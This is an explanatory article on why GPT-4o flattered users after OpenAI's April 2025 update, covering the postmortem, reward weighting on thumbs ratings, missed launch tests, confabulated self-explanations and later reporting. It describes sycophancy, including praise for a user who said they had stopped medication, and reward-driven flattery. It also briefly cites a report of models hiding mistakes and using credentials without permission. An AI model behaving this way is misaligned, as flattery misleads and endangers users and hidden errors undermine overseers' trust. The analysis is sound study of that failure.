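# Why GPT-4o flattered its users in April 2025: OpenAI's postmortem and the model's own explanations

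## The update, the rollback and how ChatGPT is trained

GPT-4o is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released it in May 2024, and it was still ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated it. The new version praised users so heavily and agreed with them so readily that the company withdrew it within days. This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter, agree with or validate the user even when doing so sacrifices truth or the user's interests.

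Two explanations of the flattery are on record, one from OpenAI and one from ChatGPT itself. OpenAI published its postmortem, an account of what failed and why, on 2 May 2025. The postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, attributed the flattery to a combination of changes in the model's training.

Anyone could ask GPT-4o for a self-explanation, meaning its own account of why it behaved as it did. In *Asking GPT-4o to judge increasingly terrible business ideas*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user wrote that GPT "is designed like a social media" to keep people using the app, and cited GPT-4o itself as the source. Chris Smith, a technology reporter, got a different answer on Monday 28 April, after a weekend of complaints. He recounts in BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o just got an upgrade that everyone immediately hated* (2025) that GPT-4o at first denied being a sycophant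 and described itself as "tuned to be professional, polite, and constructive". Smith told it to search the web for what people were saying. It found the complaints, and when he asked again, it agreed that the problem was real. The two answers Smith got contradicted each other, though only the text given to the model had changed between them.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI had already changed GPT-4o once that spring. The 27 March entry in its *Model Release Notes* describes a version that "feels more intuitive, creative, and collaborative". OpenAI began rolling out the next update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that it "improved both intelligence and personality". The release note gave little more detail, listing better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle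 changes" to how the model responds.

OpenAI later wrote that by Sunday 27 April it was clear the model was not behaving as the company had expected. Altman posted late that day that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". He referred to more than one update, but the postmortem deals only with the April one. Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the developer's instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Willison (2025) reported in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* that this was a temporary measure while the company dealt with the model itself.

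OpenAI began rolling back to the previous version on Monday 28 April, and the process took around 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. Free users were switched first. On Tuesday 29 April, Altman wrote that the update was "100% rolled back" for them and that paying users would follow, "hopefully later today" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*). OpenAI published its first, short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the same day. It called the withdrawn version "overly flattering or agreeable" and noted that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The much longer postmortem followed on Friday 2 May.

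The flattering version was therefore in general use for about five days. Anyone who asked ChatGPT about the episode after that was talking to a different version of GPT-4o.

### What the flattery looked like

In the most famous example, a Reddit user asked GPT-4o about a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick", and reported that the model had called it genius and advised putting $30,000 into it. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) quotes from the reply, which described the product as "performance art disguised as a gag gift" and credited the user with thinking through production, safety and marketing with "incredible instinct".

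An account on X that often criticises AI sent GPT-4o a message posing as someone who had stopped taking medication and left their family over radio signals coming through the walls. The reply, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025), included the words "good for you" and "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". A Reddit user described getting a similar reply after telling the chatbot about a decision to stop medication. OpenAI declined to comment to the BBC on that case, according to Gerken's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*. VentureBeat also reported a test by Josh Whiton, who asked about his IQ in deliberately misspelled and ungrammatical English. The model put it between 130 and 145, above at least 98 per cent of people.

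Users picked these screenshots because they were shocking, and wrote some of the prompts to provoke such replies, so the screenshots don't show how often the model behaved this way. No one disputes that it did. OpenAI went further than many of its critics and wrote that the update had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

### How training shapes a model's manner

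Comparing the two explanations requires a rough idea of where a chatbot's manner comes from. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, describes the first stage of training, called pre-training, in *Training is not the same as chatting* (2024). Developers run several terabytes of text (Wikipedia, a large part of the web, books and academic papers) through months of computation that picks out patterns in how words relate. This produces an enormous file of numbers, the model's weights, which determine its answers. OpenAI's release notes from January 2025 give June 2024 as the cutoff for GPT-4o's training data.

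A model at this stage can complete sentences but is poor at conversation. Post-training turns it into an assistant with a particular manner, and OpenAI describes two steps. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on a broad set of ideal responses written by humans or existing models. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt and a reward signal scores each one. Training then adjusts the weights to make the kinds of response that score high more likely and the kinds that score low less likely.

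OpenAI uses many reward signals at once. Some concern whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, or whether it fits the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. Others concern whether users like it. How much each signal counts matters as much as which signals are there, and a small calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan, and suppose there are only two signals:

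| | Accuracy score | User approval score | Total if accuracy counts for 80% | Total if accuracy counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Flattering answer | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

Training pushes the model towards frankness under the first mix and towards flattery under the second, even though the answers and their separate scores are the same and nobody has decided to reward flattery. OpenAI uses more signals than this example and has not said how it weights them, but it says that the set of signals and their relative weighting shape the model's behaviour.

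Rewards can also produce habits that nobody intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in which the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. Staff found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin". They then compared answers that a model had written during reinforcement learning, with and without the creatures. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the creature versions in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they audited. The habit had also spread to answers written without the Nerdy setting.

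How OpenAI found this out matters more here than the goblins themselves. Its staff had not known they were rewarding creature metaphors. They learned it from stored training outputs, the scores on those outputs and a search of the fine-tuning data. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, helped with the comparison, but it did so by going through those records, as a human analyst would.

Training changes a model's weights but leaves the model no record of what changed or why. The goblin rewards made the model more likely to mention goblins, but it had no way to look up the reward's name, the date or the engineers' reasons. A model can report facts about its own training if somebody has written them down and the text has reached it, either in the training data or during the conversation. Without such text, it can still produce an answer. When someone asked Google's chatbot Bard in March 2023 how it had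 been trained, it replied that its training data included Gmail. Google firmly denied this, and *It's infuriatingly hard to understand how closed models train on their input* (Willison, 2023) calls the answer a complete fabrication. The changed weights may still give a model some usable sense of its own habits, which experiments can test.

### What the model has in front of it

Conversations do not change the model's weights. ChatGPT writes every reply using the same weights and the context for that reply, which consists of the system prompt, the conversation so far and any other text the software inserts. A user who persuades ChatGPT to stop flattering changes the context of one conversation, which has no effect on ChatGPT for anyone else.

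OpenAI made two repairs in April. On Sunday night it gave GPT-4o a new system prompt, which changed the text the model received but not its weights. A developer can make this kind of change in minutes. The rollback restored an older set of weights.

ChatGPT's memory feature carries information from earlier conversations into the context of a new one, without changing the model's weights. On 10 April 2025, two weeks before the update, OpenAI extended it for Plus and Pro subscribers. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) explains that ChatGPT could from then on draw on all of a user's past conversations, not only on the notes it had saved. The software seems to do this by keeping a detailed summary of the user's earlier chats and inserting it into the context of each new one, according to Willison's *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (2025), which relies on an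 investigation by Johann Rehberger.

Willison discovered the feature when GPT-4o explained one of its own images. He had given it a photograph of his dog and asked for a pelican costume, and the picture it made included a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay". When he asked why, GPT-4o answered that the sign matched the setting of the photograph and that he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before. He lives there, and the town appeared in the summary of him that he got ChatGPT to print, so he could check the second reason against a written source.

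### Introspection and confabulation

A self-explanation may come from somewhere other than text. Introspection is a model's reporting of facts about itself that it gets from its own internal state, and not from anything it has read. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, sets four conditions for it:

- The model's description of its state must be accurate.
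- The description must depend on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is right, but may only be repeating a phrase from its training.
- The influence must run inside the model. A model that rereads its own replies and works out from them what it has been doing does not qualify.
- The model must have registered the fact about itself before or while putting it into words. Lindsey concedes that this is hard to show directly, and offers only indirect evidence for it.

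Comșa and Shanahan (2025) are less strict in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, requiring only that the report be accurate and that some causal process link it to the internal state. They asked Google's Gemini whether its temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. When the setting was low, the model correctly inferred this from the consistency of its own answers. They count this as a minimal case of introspection, but it fails Lindsey's third condition. The disagreement matters for flattery because a model that has just written three paragraphs of praise can read them in its context and truthfully report that it has been flattering someone.

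Confabulation is a plausible explanation that a model, or a person, produces without access to the real cause and without any intent to deceive. Comșa and Shanahan also give an example of this, in which they asked Gemini for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini had no means of doing. They argue that this most likely came from the training data, in which many human writers describe how they work.

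ChatGPT can also explain decisions it never made. The AI Weirdness post *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes opening a new conversation, with no history, and demanding an explanation for last month's advice to hire a giraffe as chief executive. ChatGPT apologised and wrote that it had relied "too heavily on superficial traits". When the complaint was about advice to plant radishes too late in the season, ChatGPT explained its supposed reasoning in a serious tone that gave no sign it had never given the advice.

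Lindsey argues that conversation alone cannot distinguish introspection from confabulation, because the two can read exactly alike. The study therefore plants a known concept in a model's internal activity and checks whether the model's reports about itself change to match. Users who questioned GPT-4o in April 2025 had only conversation to go on, and outsiders can no longer put the same questions to that model. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and four days later removed chatgpt-4o-latest, a version it had offered to outside developers. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that the most recent fixed copy still available dates from November 2024, five months before the update.

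## What OpenAI said went wrong

OpenAI published two accounts of the update, three days apart, that do not quite agree. In the first, on 29 April, it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. As a result, it said, GPT-4o had drifted towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI said little else about the cause, and nothing about the tests the update had passed or why the company had approved it. Willison found the first account "relatively thin" and much preferred the 2 May account, which reminded him of the reports engineers write after an outage.

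The remedies in the first post mostly concerned feedback and choice. OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction", offer several default personalities and let more people try a model before release. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than clicks, but flattery can also keep people satisfied for a long time. In a podcast episode that OpenAI (2025) released in July, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the company does not optimise for time spent in the product. He said it does care about long-term retention, because someone who comes back three months later must have found the product useful.

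The two posts also differ on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. On 29 April OpenAI listed these clicks among the things it ordinarily uses to train its models. On 2 May it wrote that the April update had introduced "an additional reward signal" based on them. These statements can both be true, because a company can use clicks to pick training examples or compare two versions of a model without rewarding the model for getting them. As early as August 2024, OpenAI mentioned in its release notes that it was experimenting with "new research methods based on user feedback". Willison was surprised that the clicks had apparently never served as a reward before, since OpenAI had been collecting them for a couple of years. OpenAI did not state outright that this was the first time. If clicks had already shaped earlier, less flattering versions of GPT-4o, the data alone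 cannot explain what happened in April, and OpenAI must have changed how it used the data or how much weight it gave them.

### The causal claim

In its explanation of 2 May, OpenAI said it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, all aimed at personality and helpfulness. For each update, its staff try out many small changes to the training process separately, then combine them in a single model and evaluate that model for launch.

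The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This probably made the shift towards flattery larger, because user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

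OpenAI hedged nearly every step of its explanation. Four days after the rollback began, it called this an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It was most careful about memory. The update changed when GPT-4o saves a memory, but OpenAI's warning was about how stored information affects later conversations. OpenAI had seen stored information make sycophancy worse "in some cases" but had no evidence that it does so broadly. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025), a researcher who specialises in post-training, takes this to mean that memory made the flattery worse for some people and changed nothing for most. He adds that such effects are extremely hard to test for, because OpenAI would have to invent test users who cover the whole range of normal use.

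In the postmortem, OpenAI did not say what the fresher data consisted of or how it could make a model more flattering. It described a mechanism only for the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal.

Invented numbers can again show how this works, and this time they give the exact point at which flattery wins. A candid reply to a bad business plan scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.4 on thumbs, and a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.8. Training uses a weighted average of the two signals, in which thumbs carry a share *w* of the weight:

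- Candid reply: 0.7(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.7 − 0.3*w*
- Flattering reply: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.8*w* = 0.5 + 0.3*w*

The flattering reply scores higher when 0.5 + 0.3*w* is greater than 0.7 − 0.3*w*, which happens when *w* exceeds one third. Thumbs can therefore change which reply scores higher while the primary signal still counts for more than half. Adding thumbs also reduces the primary signal's share of the total, even if engineers leave its weight unchanged. If that weight stays at 1 and they add thumbs with a weight of 0.5, thumbs make up a third of the total and the two replies tie.

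The same numbers can illustrate how changes that look harmless separately might do damage together. Suppose thumbs carry 25 per cent of the weight, which is below the tipping point, and a second change gives the model better facts to support its flattery. The flattering reply then scores 0.6 on the primary signal instead of 0.5.

| | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 0.700 | 0.500 |
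| Thumbs at 25% only | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Second change only | 0.700 | 0.600 |
| Both changes | 0.625 | 0.650 |

The flattering reply ranks above the candid one only with both changes. OpenAI has not described this kind of interaction, so the table shows only that its claim about combined changes makes sense.

In real training the scores change, because the model keeps finding answers that score higher. Lambert's reading of the postmortem depends on this. Developers usually obtain a reward signal by showing people two answers, asking which is better, and training a second model, called a reward model, to predict the choice. A thumbs-up rates one answer without comparing it to another. Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict the click from a single answer, and that this model was too easy for GPT-4o to exploit. He writes that reinforcement learning with several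 rewards will always optimize the simplest one. The worry is sound, though "always" is strong. In the first example, if training raises the flattering reply's thumbs score from 0.8 to 1.0, the tipping point falls from a third of the weight to a quarter.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, later supported part of this reading. On the July podcast, he described a "very complicated mix of reward models" and said that the company trains ChatGPT to answer in ways that would bring more thumbs-up. He said that such a signal, "if balanced incorrectly", can make a model more sycophantic. Chen was more definite than the postmortem about the role of balance, but he was speaking from the same company and cited no new evidence.

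Thumbs ratings may be especially likely to reward flattery. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. This is always the case with thumbs data. A user who asks about their own business plan has a stake in the verdict they rate, unlike a stranger paid to compare two answers. Lambert also wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up. People click thumbs-down in frustration, so its meaning is fairly clear, but a thumbs-up may often reward an answer for being pleasant.

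### Why the tests missed it

A bad mix of rewards would explain why GPT-4o flattered people, but not why OpenAI released it. The postmortem is much more detailed about the decision to release.

Before a launch, OpenAI runs offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed datasets. These covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the April update did well on them. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company was researching related problems, such as models that mirror their users or encourage emotional reliance, but neither had led to a release test.

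The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm a malicious user might do, so they were not aimed at a model that tells ordinary users their terrible ideas are brilliant. OpenAI also checked answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. It used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress over time than to block releases. It reserved red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, for the most advanced models and risky new products. The postmortem does not state whether the April update went through any red teaming.

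OpenAI's Model Spec already told models not to be sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes the passage, in which OpenAI asks for "a firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) the day before the rollback that it was concerning to see the company train and deploy a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted. After the postmortem, he welcomed OpenAI's plain admission that it had no sycophancy evaluation, and hoped the company would now have a test for every goal in the Spec.

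OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI measures such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, by which of two answers people prefer side by side, and by patterns of use. But the update had trained GPT-4o to earn thumbs-up clicks, so it would do well on that measure whether or not its answers had improved, and the test could not independently check the new reward. OpenAI conceded that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail, but did not point out that the tests and the new reward both used thumbs-up clicks.

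Chen's podcast remarks suggest another reason for the good result. He said that a small fraction of heavy users had flagged the problem and many ordinary users had not noticed it. If so, the average for the test group could have looked good even though some people in it got very bad advice.

For the last and least formal check, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", experienced staff talk to each new model. Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. No one explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The update had done well in evaluations and with trial users, so OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions were reason enough to hold it back. It released the update because of the users' reaction, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

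Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the numbers over the testers. Lambert is more forgiving. He estimates that a release like this involves hundreds of measurements, and points out that models often feel odd in ways nobody can pin down and that researchers habitually trust what they can measure. How far to blame OpenAI depends partly on how many testers were uneasy and how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine, but OpenAI has not given either figure. OpenAI disregarded an unusual warning if testers rarely complain, but took only an ordinary risk if they complain about every release.

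This part of the postmortem is still good evidence. OpenAI could check its own records of meetings and test results. Most of what it admitted was embarrassing, and it had little reason to invent a missing sycophancy test or an ignored warning. Its account of the training is less reliable, because knowing what changed does not show which change caused the flattery.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

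OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to stop a launch, even when the A/B results looked good. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It also admitted that it had not announced the April update properly because it expected the effect to be subtle, and promised to publish fuller notes on later updates, including their known limitations.

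OpenAI did not promise in either post to stop using users' thumbs ratings as a reward, although it had just named them as a likely contributor. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, was glad the company had published the explanation but thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, wanted rewards from users to stop altogether. He thought a model that learns to cheat to win users' approval is learning to manipulate people, which is worse than the bad mathematics that results when a model learns to cheat on a mathematics test.

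OpenAI defends using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a company with so many users would be foolish to ignore that. But it could use the clicks to find faults without training the model to maximise thumbs-ups. It is unclear whether OpenAI has moved in that direction. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), a post from August, OpenAI wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback" after the rollback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, but it gave no details of the change.

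OpenAI has, however, published results on the testing gap. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the model that succeeded GPT-4o in August, describes a score for how sycophantic an answer is. OpenAI used this score as a reward signal to train GPT-5 directly to avoid flattery. On an offline evaluation where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast version 0.052 and its slower reasoning version 0.040. In early A/B tests, the fast version gave sycophantic answers 69 per cent less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75 per cent less often to paying users.

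These are large improvements by OpenAI's own measure. But a model trained on a sycophancy score should do well on a sycophancy test, and it is unclear from the card how much the scoring differed between training and evaluation. The random sample of answers to real users is therefore more informative than the fixed test set, provided the grading is sound. The comparison is also with that summer's GPT-4o and includes no figure for the version OpenAI withdrew in April, so it cannot show how much worse that version was than the ones before and after it.

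OpenAI closed other gaps more slowly. In May, emotional reliance was still a research topic outside the release process. It got its own evaluation set in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* in October 2025. The following month, a company spokesperson argued in Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) that warmth and sycophancy come from different behaviours, and that OpenAI can train and test them separately. The company could not have been as confident in April, when testers noticed the model's tone but no launch test measured its agreement with users. In September 2026, OpenAI set up a formal process to investigate and publicly report unexpected or concerning model behaviour, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026).

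### What the postmortem leaves out

The postmortem gives a lot of detail about how OpenAI decided to launch the update but little about how the training went wrong. OpenAI did not disclose what its primary reward signal was, how much weight any signal had before or after the update, how many clicks it used, how it selected them, or what the unnamed "others" among the changes were. John Pressman, who writes about language models, thought the post was better than nothing but had too little detail for outsiders to tell an ordinary deployment mistake from an emergency. They could not know whether OpenAI had been careless or had taken every reasonable precaution and failed anyway, which he considered the worse news.

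The postmortem's most important omission is an ablation, which OpenAI did not claim to have run. In an ablation, researchers retrain a model with one change removed and everything else the same, then measure the difference. To test OpenAI's explanation, they would retrain the April update without the thumbs signal and see how much of the flattery disappeared. To test the claim that the changes did their harm in combination, they would also need versions with each change alone. Three changes make eight possible versions, including one with none of them, and the unnamed changes would add more. Training and testing them all takes time and computing power, and OpenAI published its account within a week of the faulty release.

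Without that experiment, the statement that each change "had looked beneficial individually" doesn't show that each was harmless alone. OpenAI had tried the changes separately, but its deployment evaluations did not track sycophancy. A version with only the thumbs signal could have been very flattering and still have looked beneficial, especially if the people trying it enjoyed the flattery. The thumbs signal may have been enough to cause the problem without memory or fresher data, or it may have contributed little.

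Critics have sometimes described the cause with more certainty than the documents support. Georgetown Law states that OpenAI "applied heavier weights on user satisfaction metrics", but the company wrote only that it had added a signal and that the changes together had weakened the primary signal. The postmortem describes the system prompt only as part of the fix, although one OpenAI employee had publicly blamed it for the behaviour.

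Lambert reports that a surprising number of respected figures in AI believed OpenAI had wanted ChatGPT to flatter users and retreated only because of the backlash. He thinks they mistook a training and testing error for malice, and says that the people he has talked to who train model behaviour at AI companies are not thinking about user retention at all. His evidence is private conversation, and the postmortem cannot settle whether the flattery was deliberate. It does show that OpenAI wanted users to like the new version and launched it because they seemed to. That is far from deciding to make ChatGPT flatter people, but it helps explain why nobody treated users' approval as a warning sign.

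In a brief published at the end of July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had released no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. It also asked who had authorised the April update and what score would have been bad enough to stop it. In a subpoena dated 12 June 2026, attorneys general from 42 states demanded company records on subjects including model sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

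## What employees and reporters added to OpenAI's account

OpenAI employees have since told reporters things that the company left out of its postmortem. The fullest account is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former staff, including executives, safety engineers and researchers. Some spoke with OpenAI's approval, and others stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs. The article came out seven months after the update, so hindsight may have sharpened some of their memories.

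### The trial that HH won

For the April update, OpenAI's engineers built many versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different training recipe. They picked the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety and A/B tested those with some users. A version that staff came to call HH stood out. Users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily.

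OpenAI had listed "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but it wrote only that the trial users seemed to like the model and did not mention that they also came back more often. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025. Nick Turley, who oversaw the update, told them that the company had hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023. He said the decision was controversial because OpenAI had until then judged its work by how impressive the research was, and some colleagues did not see why usage mattered.

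On OpenAI's podcast in July, Turley had defended long-term retention as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. A trial before launch is unlikely to last the three months he had in mind. It can show whether users return the next day, but praise may be enough to bring them back that soon.

Return rates could have pushed ChatGPT towards flattery even if OpenAI never used them in training, because they were among the results that favoured HH. Suppose a company tests five versions of a model and releases the one with the best return rate. If flattery and return rates both vary between versions along a normal (bell-shaped) curve, with a correlation of 0.5, the released version will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean for returns and 0.58 (0.5 × 1.16) above the mean for flattery. The company would therefore tend to release a more flattering model than average without anyone intending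 it. The correlation is invented, and if flattery did nothing to bring users back, it would be zero and choosing by return rate would not favour flattery.

### What the testers noticed

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did the "vibe check" on HH. A member told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said HH felt off. The reporters write that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users with over-the-top language. Three employees said Model Behavior created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, although OpenAI had written that it "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing.

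Both accounts could be literally true. In the same passage of the postmortem, OpenAI conceded that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the Slack channel may be where they did. The article gives no date for the channel, which could have dealt with GPT-4o in general. The testers could also have complained about HH there but raised no formal objection when the company decided on the launch, and OpenAI may have counted only a formal objection as a flag.

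OpenAI may also have understated what its testers had told it. In the reporters' narrative, the channel comes before the launch decision, and "slightly off" is a weak summary of a complaint about over-the-top validation. *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025) notes that in February 2025, two months before the update, members of the team had told The Verge that they wanted to rid ChatGPT of "empty praise". They would probably have recognised the same problem in HH.

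The most likely explanation is that testers noticed the flattery and discussed it among themselves, while the people who approved the launch heard a vaguer complaint about tone. This is a guess, but the date of the Slack channel and its first few messages would help a lot in checking it.

How harshly to judge OpenAI depends partly on whether its testers had identified what was wrong with the model. Lambert excused the company to some extent because models often feel odd in ways that nobody can identify, but that excuse is much weaker if the testers had done so. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, would have given the testers a veto either way. He argued in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that if testers cannot say why a model feels wrong, the company has to find out before it can launch.

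OpenAI also seems to have been closer to having a proper test for sycophancy than its postmortem suggested. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was already working on sycophancy evaluations when HH came out. Anthropic had developed such an evaluation in 2022.

### Training on what users liked

On Monday 28 April, the teams that work on ChatGPT met in an improvised war room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. They reviewed what had gone into HH and, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, found that they had given too much weight in training to the exchanges users liked.

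The article's account agrees with the postmortem about user feedback but is much more definite. It leaves out memory, fresher data and the idea that several individually harmless changes did damage together. It doesn't independently confirm the postmortem, since both presumably came out of the same investigation. The article describes no retraining experiment, and on the Friday of that week OpenAI was still calling its conclusions an early assessment. Staff may have become more certain later, or the reporters may have left the hedges out when they shortened the finding.

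OpenAI may already have had the material for a better test. If it kept the many candidate versions of the model, it could run a sycophancy evaluation on all of them and see which training choices were associated with flattery. This would take less compute than training new models for an ablation, but the results would be harder to interpret if the candidates' training differed in several ways at once. The postmortem contains no such comparison.

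Reporting in The Wall Street Journal suggests that users' preferences had been shaping GPT-4o for much longer than one update. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes a method that OpenAI staff called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side, and OpenAI trained the model on which ones they preferred. According to one person involved, a language model first learns to have the same preferences as the users, and engineers then put it into the training algorithm and "max out the score". That language model is a standard reward model based on the preferences of ChatGPT's own users.

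Before GPT-4o's release, versions with a lot of this training improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Engineers therefore kept using the signals in later updates, even though some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. The approach also raised the number of daily users, an increase that one person who worked on the model called a "'wow' bump". Training on users' preferences therefore probably brings people back, though it is unclear how much of the increase came from flattery.

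If the Journal's sources are right, OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o heavily on what users liked before the April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said in the postmortem that its reward signals consider whether users like an answer. But it mentioned side-by-side comparisons only as a way of testing models, so a reader would not have guessed that it also trained on them. This makes HH's good trial result even less informative, because OpenAI was treating success in such comparisons as evidence of improvement after training GPT-4o to win them.

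OpenAI told the Journal that it had since adjusted its training so that user feedback would not influence future models too strongly. This is a little more specific than its August 2025 statement that it had changed how it uses feedback. The company has not stopped using feedback, and in a December 2025 memo to staff, Altman called for "better use of user signals" to improve ChatGPT.

### The version OpenAI went back to

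After the rollback, OpenAI told users they were on "an earlier version with more balanced behavior". Published accounts disagree about which version this was. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, identifies it as the version dated 20 November 2024. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, which OpenAI had released in late March 2025. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a Wall Street Journal report from February 2026 republished by To Vima, also gives a March version.

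The March date is right. OpenAI's release notes list updates to GPT-4o on 29 January, 27 March and 25 April 2025, and OpenAI wrote in the 29 April entry that it had reverted "the most recent update". That would restore the March version, since returning to November's would have meant undoing all three updates. The confusion probably comes from the model names OpenAI gives outside developers. They could use the March version only as chatgpt-4o-latest, a label that moves to each new version. OpenAI had promised a dated copy but had not yet released it, so the newest GPT-4o with a date in its name was November's.

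GG was more balanced than HH, but it was also sycophantic. Altman's complaint about "the last couple of" updates covered both, and the Journal's 2026 report says that the model remained sycophantic after the rollback. On 22 April, two days before OpenAI began the general release of HH, Crouse blamed the March update for a fawning manner that Reddit users had already discussed in threads with thousands of upvotes. On 25 April, less than ten minutes after Altman announced the new update, a user on X told him that ChatGPT had been "feeling very yes-man like lately". Altman replied "yeah it glazes too much" ("glazes" is slang for "flatters"), according to The Verge's report on the rollback.

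OpenAI could have rolled back to a version before GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that it chose not to because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people were therefore using GG again.

OpenAI's explanation can therefore account for only part of the flattery. The company introduced the extra thumbs reward with the April update, so that reward cannot have made GG flattering, though it may well have made HH worse. Training on side-by-side choices is a more likely cause of the flattery the two versions shared, because OpenAI had used it throughout. The problem may also have started before GG. Crouse blamed the March update because of its timing, but Model Behavior was already discussing empty praise in February.

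### Parakhin's claim about memory profiles

A different explanation spread on X while users were still complaining. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that "when we were first shipping Memory" the plan was to let users see and edit the profiles the AI had written about them. He said people were so offended by descriptions like "has narcissistic tendencies" that the team had to hide the profiles. "Hence this batch of the extreme sycophancy RLHF," he added, referring to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's preferences. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn't handle the truth about themselves* presents the posts as an explanation for why ChatGPT became more agreeable.

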